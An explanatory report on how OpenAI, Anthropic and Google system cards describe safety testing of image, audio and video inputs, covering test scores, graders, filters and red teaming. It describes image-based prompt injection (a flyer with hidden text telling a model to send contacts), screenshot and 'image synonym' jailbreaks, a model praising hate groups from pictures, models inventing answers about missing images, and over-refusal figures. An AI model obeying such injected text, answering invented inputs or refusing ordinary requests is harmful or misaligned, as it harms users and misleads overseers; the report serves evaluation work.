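# How AI developers' system cards report safety testing of image, audio and video inputs

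## What is a system card, and what can go wrong with images, sound and video?

A system card is a document that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes with a model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for safety and what safeguards it has. OpenAI and Anthropic, two large American developers, use the name "system card"; Google publishes a similar but shorter document called a model card. The models hold conversations, write software and operate computers. Most accept pictures as well as typed text, and some also accept speech and video. Most of the published safety results concern typed text, so it is unclear how the same models behave when a request arrives as a photograph, a recording or a screenshot.

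Developers write their own system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for a model that handles text, images and sound, describes the work OpenAI did before release, including attacks by outside testers, tests for severe risks and the protections it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents a similar set of pre-release tests. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November 2026, the day the model came out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model of that name on 30 September. A later post by Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October, the same date that Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives for the card.

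Cards change after publication, so anyone who cites one should note the version. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three later days that month. It corrected scores on a health test that it had misconfigured, and added appendices on two smaller models and an agent product. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after two days, partly because some figures were labelled with the wrong model's name.

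A card also reports only a selection of the developer's tests. Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub summaries that it ran more evaluations than it summarises there, and refers readers to the full cards for all the results it has made public. A developer may have tested spoken requests even if its card reports no such test.

Two other kinds of document are easy to confuse with a system card. One is a safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework exists before any particular model, and the card records the level that model reached under it. OpenAI, for instance, judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and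 announced that finding and the extra protections that accompanied it in the model's card.

A technical report covers more broadly how a developer built a model and how well it performs. In the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Google (2025) explained that it puts essential information in the model card, publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and issues further reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) still describes such cards as summaries for developers. The fuller safety material for Gemini 4 Argon is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than ninety pages long. It would be unfair to conclude that Google tested less because its model card is shorter than one of Anthropic's system cards.

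### Where the cards come from

Model cards were originally much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for every released model, with nine sections running from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. They were motivated partly by commercial face recognition systems that had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, and by later research that found higher error rates for darker-skinned women. They therefore asked developers to break results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. They did not ask companies to disclose proprietary training methods. Their two sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. The format spread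 widely enough that *What's documented in AI* (2024) could analyse some 32,000 cards. A short table can cover the errors of a smile detector, which has one task, but no table can cover everything a person might ask a general-purpose model about a photograph.

### What the models accept, and how

The table below draws on OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's Transparency Hub and the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The entry for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the software directory TrustList (*GPT-6.2 Astra*) and matches OpenAI's page for the earlier model.

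| Model | Text | Images | Audio | Video | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | No | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Yes | No | No | TrustList |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes, including voice dictation | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Google DeepMind |

Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon also works from visual material. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows it building simulations from robot camera feeds, people's first-person videos and sketches on paper.

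All these models compute with tokens, which for text are words or parts of words. Software turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the model works out its reply from the sequence of lists. Pictures must be converted to the same form. Usually a separate network, the encoder, divides the picture into patches and produces lists of numbers for them, which join the sequence alongside those for the words. The details of this conversion matter for safety. According to NVIDIA, which offers Google's downloadable Gemma 4 models, users can set those models to represent a picture with 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. NVIDIA recommends the low settings for captions and video and the high ones for documents and small print. A typed page of 500 words comes to roughly 650 tokens, so at the lowest setting a photograph of that page gets about a ninth of the tokens that its text would take.

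Models commonly process video as a series of still frames. One Gemma 4 model accepts up to 60 seconds of video at one frame per second, so it misses anything that happens between frames.

A model can receive sound in two ways. A speech recogniser can first transcribe the words, so that the model receives ordinary text without the speaker's tone and accent. Anthropic lists voice dictation under text, which suggests that it is transcribed first. Alternatively, the model can process the sound itself, as OpenAI's GPT-4o does with a single network for text, images and audio. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents a Google model that has no encoders. ChatAI's *Google's New Gemma 4 12B Brings Audio, Vision, and AI Reasoning* explains that the raw audio signal goes straight into the same numerical space as text tokens.

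In safety training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and adjusts it until it refuses them or answers safely. If nearly all of those requests are typed, the adjustment ties safe behaviour to the numbers that typed requests produce. A photograph of the same sentence produces different numbers. The model may well bring the two together a few steps later, since it could hardly answer questions about pictures otherwise, and then the refusal carries over. But nothing in the design guarantees this, and the match is probably weakest for things that rarely have a typed equivalent, such as a diagram or a tone of voice. (Dictated speech is the easy case: once it is text, training on text applies.)

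Direct evidence is limited. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 against malicious instructions in the material it reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 0.2% of the time in coding and 24.4% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. The gap is suggestive, but the two kinds of task differ in much more than the form of the input.

### Five risks

The harm in a request may be apparent only from its text and image together. For example, someone might photograph two bottles of cleaning fluid and ask, "Would these work better mixed?" Neither the question nor the photograph is harmful alone, but answering yes could lead the person to make toxic gas. A filter that checks the text and image separately will miss this danger. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on disallowed requests that combine text and images, which is the right format for catching this problem, although such a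 request can still be plainly harmful from its text alone.

Pictures and screens can also be used for prompt injection, in which an attacker places commands in material the model will read so that it acts against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a photographed flyer and never notice an instruction at the bottom, in pale grey print, to send the user's contacts to a stranger. Models are most exposed in computer use, where they work from screenshots and send back clicks and keystrokes, because every advertisement or email on the screen becomes part of their input.

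A model can also make sensitive guesses about people. If a user uploads a snapshot and asks "What can you tell me about my new neighbour?", the model may guess the person's ethnicity, religion or health, or try to identify them from their face. A voice recording invites similar guesses because it carries hints of age, origin and mood. Such guesses can expose something private or, if wrong, attach a false label to a stranger. Mitchell and colleagues recognised this problem even for simple image classifiers, and advised developers to consult privacy, policy and legal experts about which groups a system may responsibly infer.

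A model can also misread its input or invent it. For example, a user might photograph a medicine label and ask how much to take, and the model might read 5 milligrams as 50. If the upload fails, the model might describe a label anyway. Anthropic's automated audit of model behaviour includes a check for whether a model will "hallucinate inputs". Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely to do so than earlier models, though this check may not involve images.

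How often leading models misread pictures changes as new models are released. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* judged that neither company's models were "all that good" at understanding images. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, which is reputed to read photographs better, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT GPT-6.2 is supposed to be better at understanding photos* set out to test this. Rao reports that Gemini 4 Argon scores 87% on a benchmark of physical and spatial reasoning, ahead of every other leading model, but it still misses about one point in eight. Rao also shows Argon controlling a four-legged robot, where a misreading can cause a wrong movement.

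The last risk is that a model gives dangerous help that depends on what an image shows. A student might upload a photograph of a laboratory dish in which nothing has grown and ask what went wrong. A good diagnosis would help the student learn, but it may also give someone trying to grow a dangerous virus help that written instructions cannot, because the clue is in how the dish looks. Besides counting refusals, the developer therefore needs a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether the model could give such help at all. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes one candidate, the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions about laboratory problems come with images. Anthropic uses it in judging whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons.

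### Fixed tests and determined attackers

Much of the testing in the cards is automated evaluation, in which the developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model and a grader (a program or another model) scores the responses. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, adjusting their approach as they learn what works.

In Anthropic's election tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, which used text requests, simulated conversations revealed failures that a fixed set of requests had missed. The fixed set held 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Haiku responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33%). Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and testing only harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Anthropic then had another AI model play a user who tried, over several messages,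 to get Haiku to break the rules. Through Anthropic's service for software developers, Haiku behaved appropriately throughout 99% of those conversations.

A developer can run a fixed set of prompts on two models and compare the results, but the set becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly stopped failing them. It built its current main set around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on such a set do not represent everyday use.

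Red teaming can find failures that nobody thought to list, but its results depend on the attackers' skill and patience, and a search that finds nothing is hard to turn into a failure rate. Fixing the number of attempts partly addresses this. In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is far stricter than an average over attempts. If a model withstands each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts are independent, it withstands 15 of them with probability 0.99^15, or about 0.86, so roughly one attacker in seven succeeds. Attackers have more to vary with pictures, since the same request can appear in another typeface, crop or drawing. A fixed test set with one picture per request covers only one of those versions.

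### The bare model and the protected system

People mostly use a model through a product with system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model. For its ChatGPT Images 2.0 image generator, OpenAI uses a separate monitoring model that checks all input text and images and blocks the request if any of them breaks the rules. The monitor then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

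A test may include such safeguards or leave them out, and a single card can report both kinds of test. OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without them, to see whether the model's own behaviour was good enough, but ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. When Anthropic tests Haiku 5.5 as an agent (a model that takes actions such as running code or using websites), it measures the model alone unless it notes otherwise. Google's Argon safety report has separate chapters for its assessment of misuse risks and its tests of misuse safeguards.

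Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are what Anthropic calls "the same underlying model", released in two configurations. Fable is for the general public and includes a system that tries to detect dangerous requests, while Mythos is for selected organisations and has far fewer restrictions. Test results for the model without safeguards apply to both, but results that include Fable's safeguards are of little use for judging Mythos.

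Test results for a bare model, without the product's filters, usually make the product look less safe than it is, because the filters would have stopped some of the failures. This is harder to assume for non-text inputs. A filter that reads only text will let a harmful picture through, and the response then depends on the bare model. A reader needs to know whether a product's safeguards examine images and sound before giving the product credit for them.

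## What does OpenAI report about image inputs?

In September 2023 OpenAI began offering GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and published an eighteen-page card on that feature alone, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). The card for GPT-6 Astra, published three years later, has an image section of three sentences and a table. That section omits much of what OpenAI reported in 2023, such as tests on photographs of people, though OpenAI may still run those tests.

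### The GPT-4V card

OpenAI learned about GPT-4V from ordinary users as well as from experts. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, put the model into an app that describes photographs. Its trial began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and grew to 16,000 by September, when they requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers found that the model could confidently make basic errors. For example, it told one of them about a menu item that did not exist. The errors became rarer and milder during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the app for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

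More than a thousand other early testers used the model over three months. OpenAI sampled their prompts and found that 20% asked for a general explanation or description of an image, including questions such as "who is this?" OpenAI also recruited outside red teamers, 25 of whom it thanks by name. It grouped their findings under six headings: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content, and "visual vulnerabilities".

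Many of these findings concern the model's unreliability. It merged neighbouring labels in a diagram and misidentified fentanyl and cocaine in drawings of their chemical structures. It could confuse left and right on medical scans, which doctors read as if the patient were facing them. When testers showed it several state flags and asked where to move, it favoured the state whose flag came first.

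The findings on hateful content are more direct evidence of whether safety training carries over from text to pictures. GPT-4V usually refused when a user typed the name of a well-known hate group. When the user supplied a picture instead of the name, it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising the group.

OpenAI set its strictest limits on photographs of people. It trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people, to refuse to state sensitive traits such as age or race, and to avoid ungrounded inferences. These are conclusions that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as a guess at someone's job from a portrait. To test identification, OpenAI used public collections of celebrity photographs, pictures of members of Congress, and photographs of employees, who stood in for private individuals. It reports that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of identification requests and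 could reduce its accuracy at naming people to 0%.

This policy disadvantaged blind users. The Be My Eyes testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, information that sighted people get by looking. OpenAI planned to let the app describe people's features without naming anyone. OpenAI left open whether a model should identify a public figure such as Alan Turing from a photograph.

For other harms, OpenAI adapted its existing text tests to use images. It made screenshots of a large set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. It also took typed requests and replaced up to two words in each with "image synonyms", such as a picture of a knife for the word "kill". Both methods change only the form of the request, so they directly test whether users can use images to get around refusals that work on text.

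After further training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI also checked the style of the refusals, counting only short ones as correct. The share with the correct style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. On screenshots of text requests that the model should refuse, OpenAI reached its internal target of 100%.

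The screenshot result depends partly on protections outside the model. For example, OpenAI uses optical character recognition to extract written words from uploaded images, then checks those words for harmful content. This can catch harmful text in a photo, but it can't detect objects such as a knife.

The 97.2% may overstate how well the model handles the pictures people actually send, too, if the test requests looked like its training examples. OpenAI made those examples from typed illicit requests. It had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful phrases in each request, replaced them with pictures from the web and had people discard the poor results. The figure also doesn't measure over-refusal, and OpenAI described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

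### The image test introduced with ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI prepared GPT-4o for release in 2024, it began its safety work with the risks of speech. OpenAI's current image test first appeared in July 2025 in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, which covers a product that browses the web and runs code for the user.

In this test, OpenAI gives the model requests that combine text with an image and that its policies disallow. A grader decides whether each response is unsafe under the relevant policy. OpenAI then reports the share of responses not judged unsafe, which it calls not_unsafe, so a score of 0.979 means the grader judged 2.1% of responses unsafe. Language models graded the text tests in the same card, and very probably graded the image tests too.

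A model can pass a safety test without refusing. If someone uploads a photograph of pills and asks how many would be fatal, a reply that withholds the number and urges the person to call a crisis line would count as safe. It would also be far better than the curt refusal that OpenAI wanted from GPT-4V on illicit requests.

The table below gives the scores for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and some of its successors. The scores come from the ChatGPT agent card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). "Thinking" models work through a problem at length before they answer, while "Instant" models respond quickly. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

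| Category | o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Extremism | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| Illicit | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 1.000 | Not listed |
| Attack planning | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Not listed |
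| Self-harm | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.989 |
| Erotic harms | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.986 |

Most of these scores are so close to 1 that the test can hardly show improvement. OpenAI retired an older text test for this reason. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI reported scores between 0.988 and 1.000 on that test, called it "relatively saturated" and introduced a harder set. The image test was nearly saturated from the start, but OpenAI was still using it fourteen months later.

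The image sections of the cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe the test in almost the same words. They include no sample requests and do not report how many requests there were or how often the text alone shows that a request is harmful. If the text is usually enough, a model could score well while making little use of the images.

The image sections also include no matching results for harmless requests, so readers cannot tell from them whether a model has become too cautious with photographs. Elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer legitimate ones, but it does not give a separate figure for requests with images.

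### When the grader is wrong

The two low self-harm scores in the table, 0.936 and 0.941, may reflect the grader more than the models. In November 2025, OpenAI treated the score for GPT-5.1 Thinking as accurate, reporting a regression on self-harm prompts with images and saying that it was working on improvements.

A month later, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about the same, and this time people at OpenAI read through the failures. They found false positives, meaning safe responses that the grader had marked as unsafe. OpenAI concluded that the model met its launch requirements and postponed fixing the grader until a later version of the test. It did not publish how many of the failures were false positives.

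The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 lists self-harm scores of 0.984 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.986 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.1 Thinking's failure rate had dropped from 6.4% to 1.6%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 5.9% to 1.4%. The most likely explanation is a better grader. If that explains the whole drop, about three quarters of the original failures were grading mistakes. But OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures come from recent versions of the older models, so the models themselves may have changed.

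Reading only the failures can only raise the score, because it finds safe responses that the grader failed but misses unsafe ones that it passed. At a score of 0.941, there are about sixteen passes for every failure, so even a small error rate among the passes would matter. OpenAI does not report a similar check of the passes.

### Questions about a missing picture

A second result in the GPT-5.2 card is more worrying, though it appears under deception rather than in the section on vision. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often the model tried to answer anyway. The same situation might arise when a user's image fails to upload.

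Some questions had strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer to these 34.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 88.8% of the time. With more lenient requirements, the rates were 34.1% and 54%, respectively.

OpenAI attributes the increase partly to the required output format. A model told to output only an integer cannot say that the chart is missing without breaking that instruction, and GPT-5.2 Thinking followed the instruction. This explains much, but not all, of the rise, because the newer model also attempted an answer 20 percentage points more often when the output requirements were lenient. OpenAI does not say how it counted replies that both guessed and mentioned the missing image.

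The strict case is probably common. Software developers often demand a bare number because another program will read it, so there may be no person to notice that the model made the number up. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found GPT-5.2 Thinking deceptive in some way 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The newer model was therefore more honest in general use, although it was much more willing to answer questions about a picture it had never received.

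### Four categories in place of six

OpenAI's image test originally had six categories: hate, extremism, self-harm, erotic harms, illicit requests and attack planning. In an addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported scores for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in all six, including 0.990 for illicit requests and 1.000 for attack planning. Those two categories were still included for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 has only the other four.

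OpenAI doesn't say beside the table why two image categories are missing, though it may have explained the change in the cards it issued in between, for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the same card, it does explain why it merged the text category "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". It may plausibly have dropped the two image categories because scores had no room left to improve, since GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 1.000 on both. But it kept the image categories for hate and erotic harms, where the scores were almost as high.

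OpenAI still reports text results for violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, but its image table no longer includes corresponding results. This matters because a picture can add practical detail to a request for help with crime. For example, someone could photograph a lock and ask how to open it, and the answer might depend on what the photograph shows.

In August 2026 OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models that ChatGPT uses. This is the full image table from the system card for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model.

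| Model | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.984 | 0.930 | 0.909 | 0.994 |

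Both new models scored below the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced, in all four categories. OpenAI describes Sol as on par with that version because no difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain each drop. It says that Luna had a minor regression on extremism "which has low statistical significance". The failure rate on extremism was 1.8% for the older model, 5.0% for Sol and 7.0% for Luna. Readers cannot check the statistics because OpenAI does not give the number of requests. Drops in all four categories for each model also look a little less like chance than any single drop does, though the two models belong to the same family and may well fail on the same requests.

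In the self-harm column of the August table, Sol failed 7.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% in the July card. The August model is a newer version, and OpenAI tested it at the lowest reasoning effort it offers, saying that most people use the models that way. Either change could have raised the failure rate, as could a change in the requests or the grader. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards and leaves the July version of Sol out of the August table. The August figures are probably the better guide to everyday use, because someone who sends a photograph to ChatGPT is more likely to be using the model at low reasoning effort.

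The same card gives Sol text scores of 0.934 on self-harm and 0.906 on extremism, compared with 0.923 and 0.950 with images. But OpenAI does not present the image requests as versions of the text requests, so the differences may only mean that one set of requests is harder. The 2023 tests with screenshots and image synonyms avoided this problem because they allowed a paired comparison. The image sections of the later cards have no such comparison, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether a picture makes these models less safe.

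Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a newer method to predict how the model would behave in real use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. This produced forecasts such as 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. OpenAI left out conversations that included anything besides text, so the method produced no forecasts for conversations with images.

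### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI ran the same image test on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Sol had scored 0.999 on hate in July, so there was little room to improve. OpenAI now calls the measure "safe completion", which it defines for the text tests as covering the model's actions as well as its words.

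The three sentences on vision are the only part of the card devoted to what happens when a user sends a harmful request with a picture. Images also appear in other parts of OpenAI's cards, for example in virology questions and in prompt injection attacks on agents that browse the web.

OpenAI runs its main text tests on the model alone, without ChatGPT's filters, but does not specify in the image sections whether it tests images the same way. If it does, the image failure rates are for the model alone. OpenAI also does not state there which of ChatGPT's filters check uploaded images or how well they work.

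### How the image generator blocks pictures

OpenAI says more about filters in the system cards for its image generator, which lets users upload pictures to edit. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checked both uploaded and generated images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an additional check that analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. For example, an ordinary photograph of a politician and the instruction "add handcuffs" are each harmless alone, but combining them produces a fake image of an arrest.

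OpenAI tested this system as a whole, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, produced a safe image for 77.0% of the prompts, and the safeguards blocked another 21.9%. The system let an unsafe image through for 1.09%, compared with 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0. None of the reductions in unsafe images was statistically significant.

The results for sexual content show how much a product can depend on its filters. Sunburst gave a safe image for 10.4% of those prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe image got through for 0.52%. Some of the blocked prompts might have led to a harmless image, since OpenAI refuses certain requests before the generator starts. Testing the model without its safeguards would probably have made the product look very dangerous. The chat models' image scores, by contrast, come with no figure for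 the product with its safeguards.

Even here, OpenAI reports no separate result for uploaded images. It groups "image-based requests" with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and others in a remainder category, where 1.64% of prompts led to an unsafe image. It also cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that some policies have fewer test prompts than others. The published percentages for extremism would fit a set of 39 prompts and, if so, the improvement from 2.56% to zero between the two versions is a difference of one image.

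## What does Anthropic report about image inputs?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which accept images as well as text. Their system card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), describes a safety test in which every request included an image. Anthropic gave the number of test cases and the number that two of the models passed, and it printed larger copies of the images from three example prompts so that others could repeat the prompts. OpenAI's recent image sections give no counts or examples. But Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published two and a half years after the Claude 3 card, lists no section on a test of this kind.

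### The Claude 3 exercise

Anthropic's Trust & Safety team held multi-turn conversations with the models, using prompts that combined images and text. The conversations covered sensitive or harmful topics, including child safety, dangerous weapons, hate speech, violent extremism, fraud and illegal substances. The team wanted to find weaknesses and set a baseline for evaluating models over time.

Each pairing of an image with a conversation received two pass/fail judgements. The first was whether the model responded harmlessly, in line with Anthropic's usage policy, terms of service and the written principles it uses in training. The second was whether the response was desirable, meaning that the model identified and described the prompt accurately and gave a thorough, informative reply.

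A response can be harmless without being informative. If someone uploads a photograph of a forged cheque and asks how to make the signature more convincing, a bare "I can't help with that" is one such response. A compliment on the handwriting from a model that mistook the cheque for a birthday card would also be harmless, but only because the model had misread the image.

Opus responded harmlessly in 370 of 378 cases (97.9%) and Sonnet in 375 (99.2%). The difference of five cases is too small to show that Opus, the more capable model, was less safe. A chart accompanies these figures, but the text gives no rate for desirable responses and no result for Haiku. It also doesn't break down the failures by topic, which matters because a failure on child safety would be far more alarming than one on fraud.

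Anthropic reported that the models sometimes misidentified what was in an image, and sometimes failed to notice or acknowledge that an image was harmful, especially when the text beside it seemed innocuous. The second weakness is the relevant one for requests like the one with the photograph of two cleaning fluids.

Anthropic described these cases as "harmless but still undesirable" and used them to improve its models. They therefore counted as passes in the harmlessness figures, so poor image recognition may have raised the scores. A model that mistakes a bomb component for plumbing can't give much dangerous advice about it. If its vision improves, it might respond to the same prompt with an informed refusal or with real help. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to later models, even if Anthropic's safety training has stayed as good as it was.

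Anthropic warned that the Claude 3 models sometimes did worse with small or low-resolution images. For a benchmark of science diagrams, it enlarged some of the pictures so that the longer side measured 800 pixels, and performance improved by 3–4%. Enlarging a picture adds no information, so the models were reading the same diagram better when it was larger. People send harmful pictures in all sizes, including blurry crops, but Anthropic's account of the red-team exercise doesn't cover image size.

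The exercise used sensitive or harmful topics, so it also did not measure how often the models refuse harmless pictures. Anthropic did measure over-refusal on text, using XSTest, a set of about 200 harmless prompts. Opus wrongly refused 9% of them, compared with 35.1% for the older Claude 2.1. The card states that Claude models refuse to identify anyone in photographs, but it gives no refusal rate. OpenAI had published such a rate for GPT-4V six months earlier.

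### The missing follow-up

Anthropic could have compared its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the baseline when it released the model in June 2024. It issued an addendum to the Claude 3 card instead of a new card, saying the model was an evolution of the same family. In the addendum, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms earlier Claude models on all five image benchmarks reported. Human raters also preferred it to Opus 61% of the time for following instructions about images. The addendum gives no figures from image red teaming, perhaps partly because it is only eight pages long.

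In October 2024, Anthropic published a second addendum, covering an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the new Claude 3.5 Haiku. This time it reported that its safety teams had conducted "rigorous multimodal red-team exercises", some of which tested Sonnet's new ability to operate a computer. It gave no figures for these exercises. The missing figures therefore did not mean that Anthropic had stopped red-teaming its models with images.

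The same addendum describes red teaming across fourteen policy areas in six languages (English, Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese), but does not specify how many of the prompts included images. Anthropic reported the results in words rather than numbers, stating that overall harm rates for the upgraded Sonnet were "similar to, but slightly improved over" those of the original, and that both new models struggled with nuanced requests and with requests framed as fiction, role-play or art.

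A verbal summary like this leaves out a lot, as the text results in the same document show. Anthropic tested refusals on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. The upgraded Sonnet refused 89.2% of the toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the original, so the share it did not refuse tripled from 3.6% to 10.8%. The upgraded model also wrongly refused fewer non-toxic prompts, 5.3% compared with 11.0% for the original.

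These numbers don't contradict the verbal summary, because a model can respond safely without refusing and the red team used different prompts. But they do show that the model had become more willing to answer both kinds of request. The same may have happened with images, but the addendum has no numbers that would show whether it did.

Anthropic says the addendum leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku's results on image benchmarks because the model was going to accept only text at launch. That reason doesn't apply to the upgraded Sonnet, which accepted images and whose benchmark results Anthropic published in full.

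The table lists the image safety and image ability results from these cards side by side. MathVista is a benchmark of math problems that include pictures.

| Card | Date | Ability with images | Safety with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Five benchmarks; Opus scored 50.5% on MathVista | Opus harmless in 97.9% of 378 cases, Sonnet in 99.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Same five benchmarks; 67.7% on MathVista | No red-team figures |
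| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Same five benchmarks; 70.7% on MathVista | Red teaming reported, without figures |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Four tests under the heading "Multimodal" | No separate section in the contents |

Readers can compare Anthropic's capability figures from one 2024 model to the next. Neither addendum reports a second safety result to compare with the baseline, although Anthropic had set up the baseline for that purpose.

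### How Anthropic tests harmful requests now

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about eighteen of them in the section "Safeguards and harmlessness". The central test has three parts. In the first, Anthropic gives the model single harmful requests and mainly measures the harmless response rate, the share of responses that do not facilitate the harm. The second part measures over-refusal, using benign requests that touch on sensitive subjects. The third part uses longer conversations, which can expose a model that refuses at first but complies later.

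Separate tests cover child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections. Some of these subjects were also in the 2024 Claude 3 exercise, which used them as headings for conversations about images. The 2026 headings do not mention the form of the request.

Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5.1, the configuration with fewer restrictions. The model rarely refused benign requests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. In long conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested the model on claude.ai, its chat website, where a system prompt (instructions supplied before the user's first message) includes safety guidance. With that guidance, the model handled harmful requests better in both short and long exchanges.

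The claude.ai result might carry over to images because a system prompt, unlike a text-only filter, affects how the model responds to any input. Anthropic's summary does not break down the results by type of input, so it does not show whether the system prompt works as well when the harmful content is in an image.

The card's table of contents lists "Multimodal" only as a heading under capabilities. That section covers four tests in about seven pages: Chartography, BenchCAD, GDP.pdf and OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. Anthropic is careful with these scores. In February 2026 it corrected the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which had given the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of image understanding, as 70.7% instead of 70.6%.

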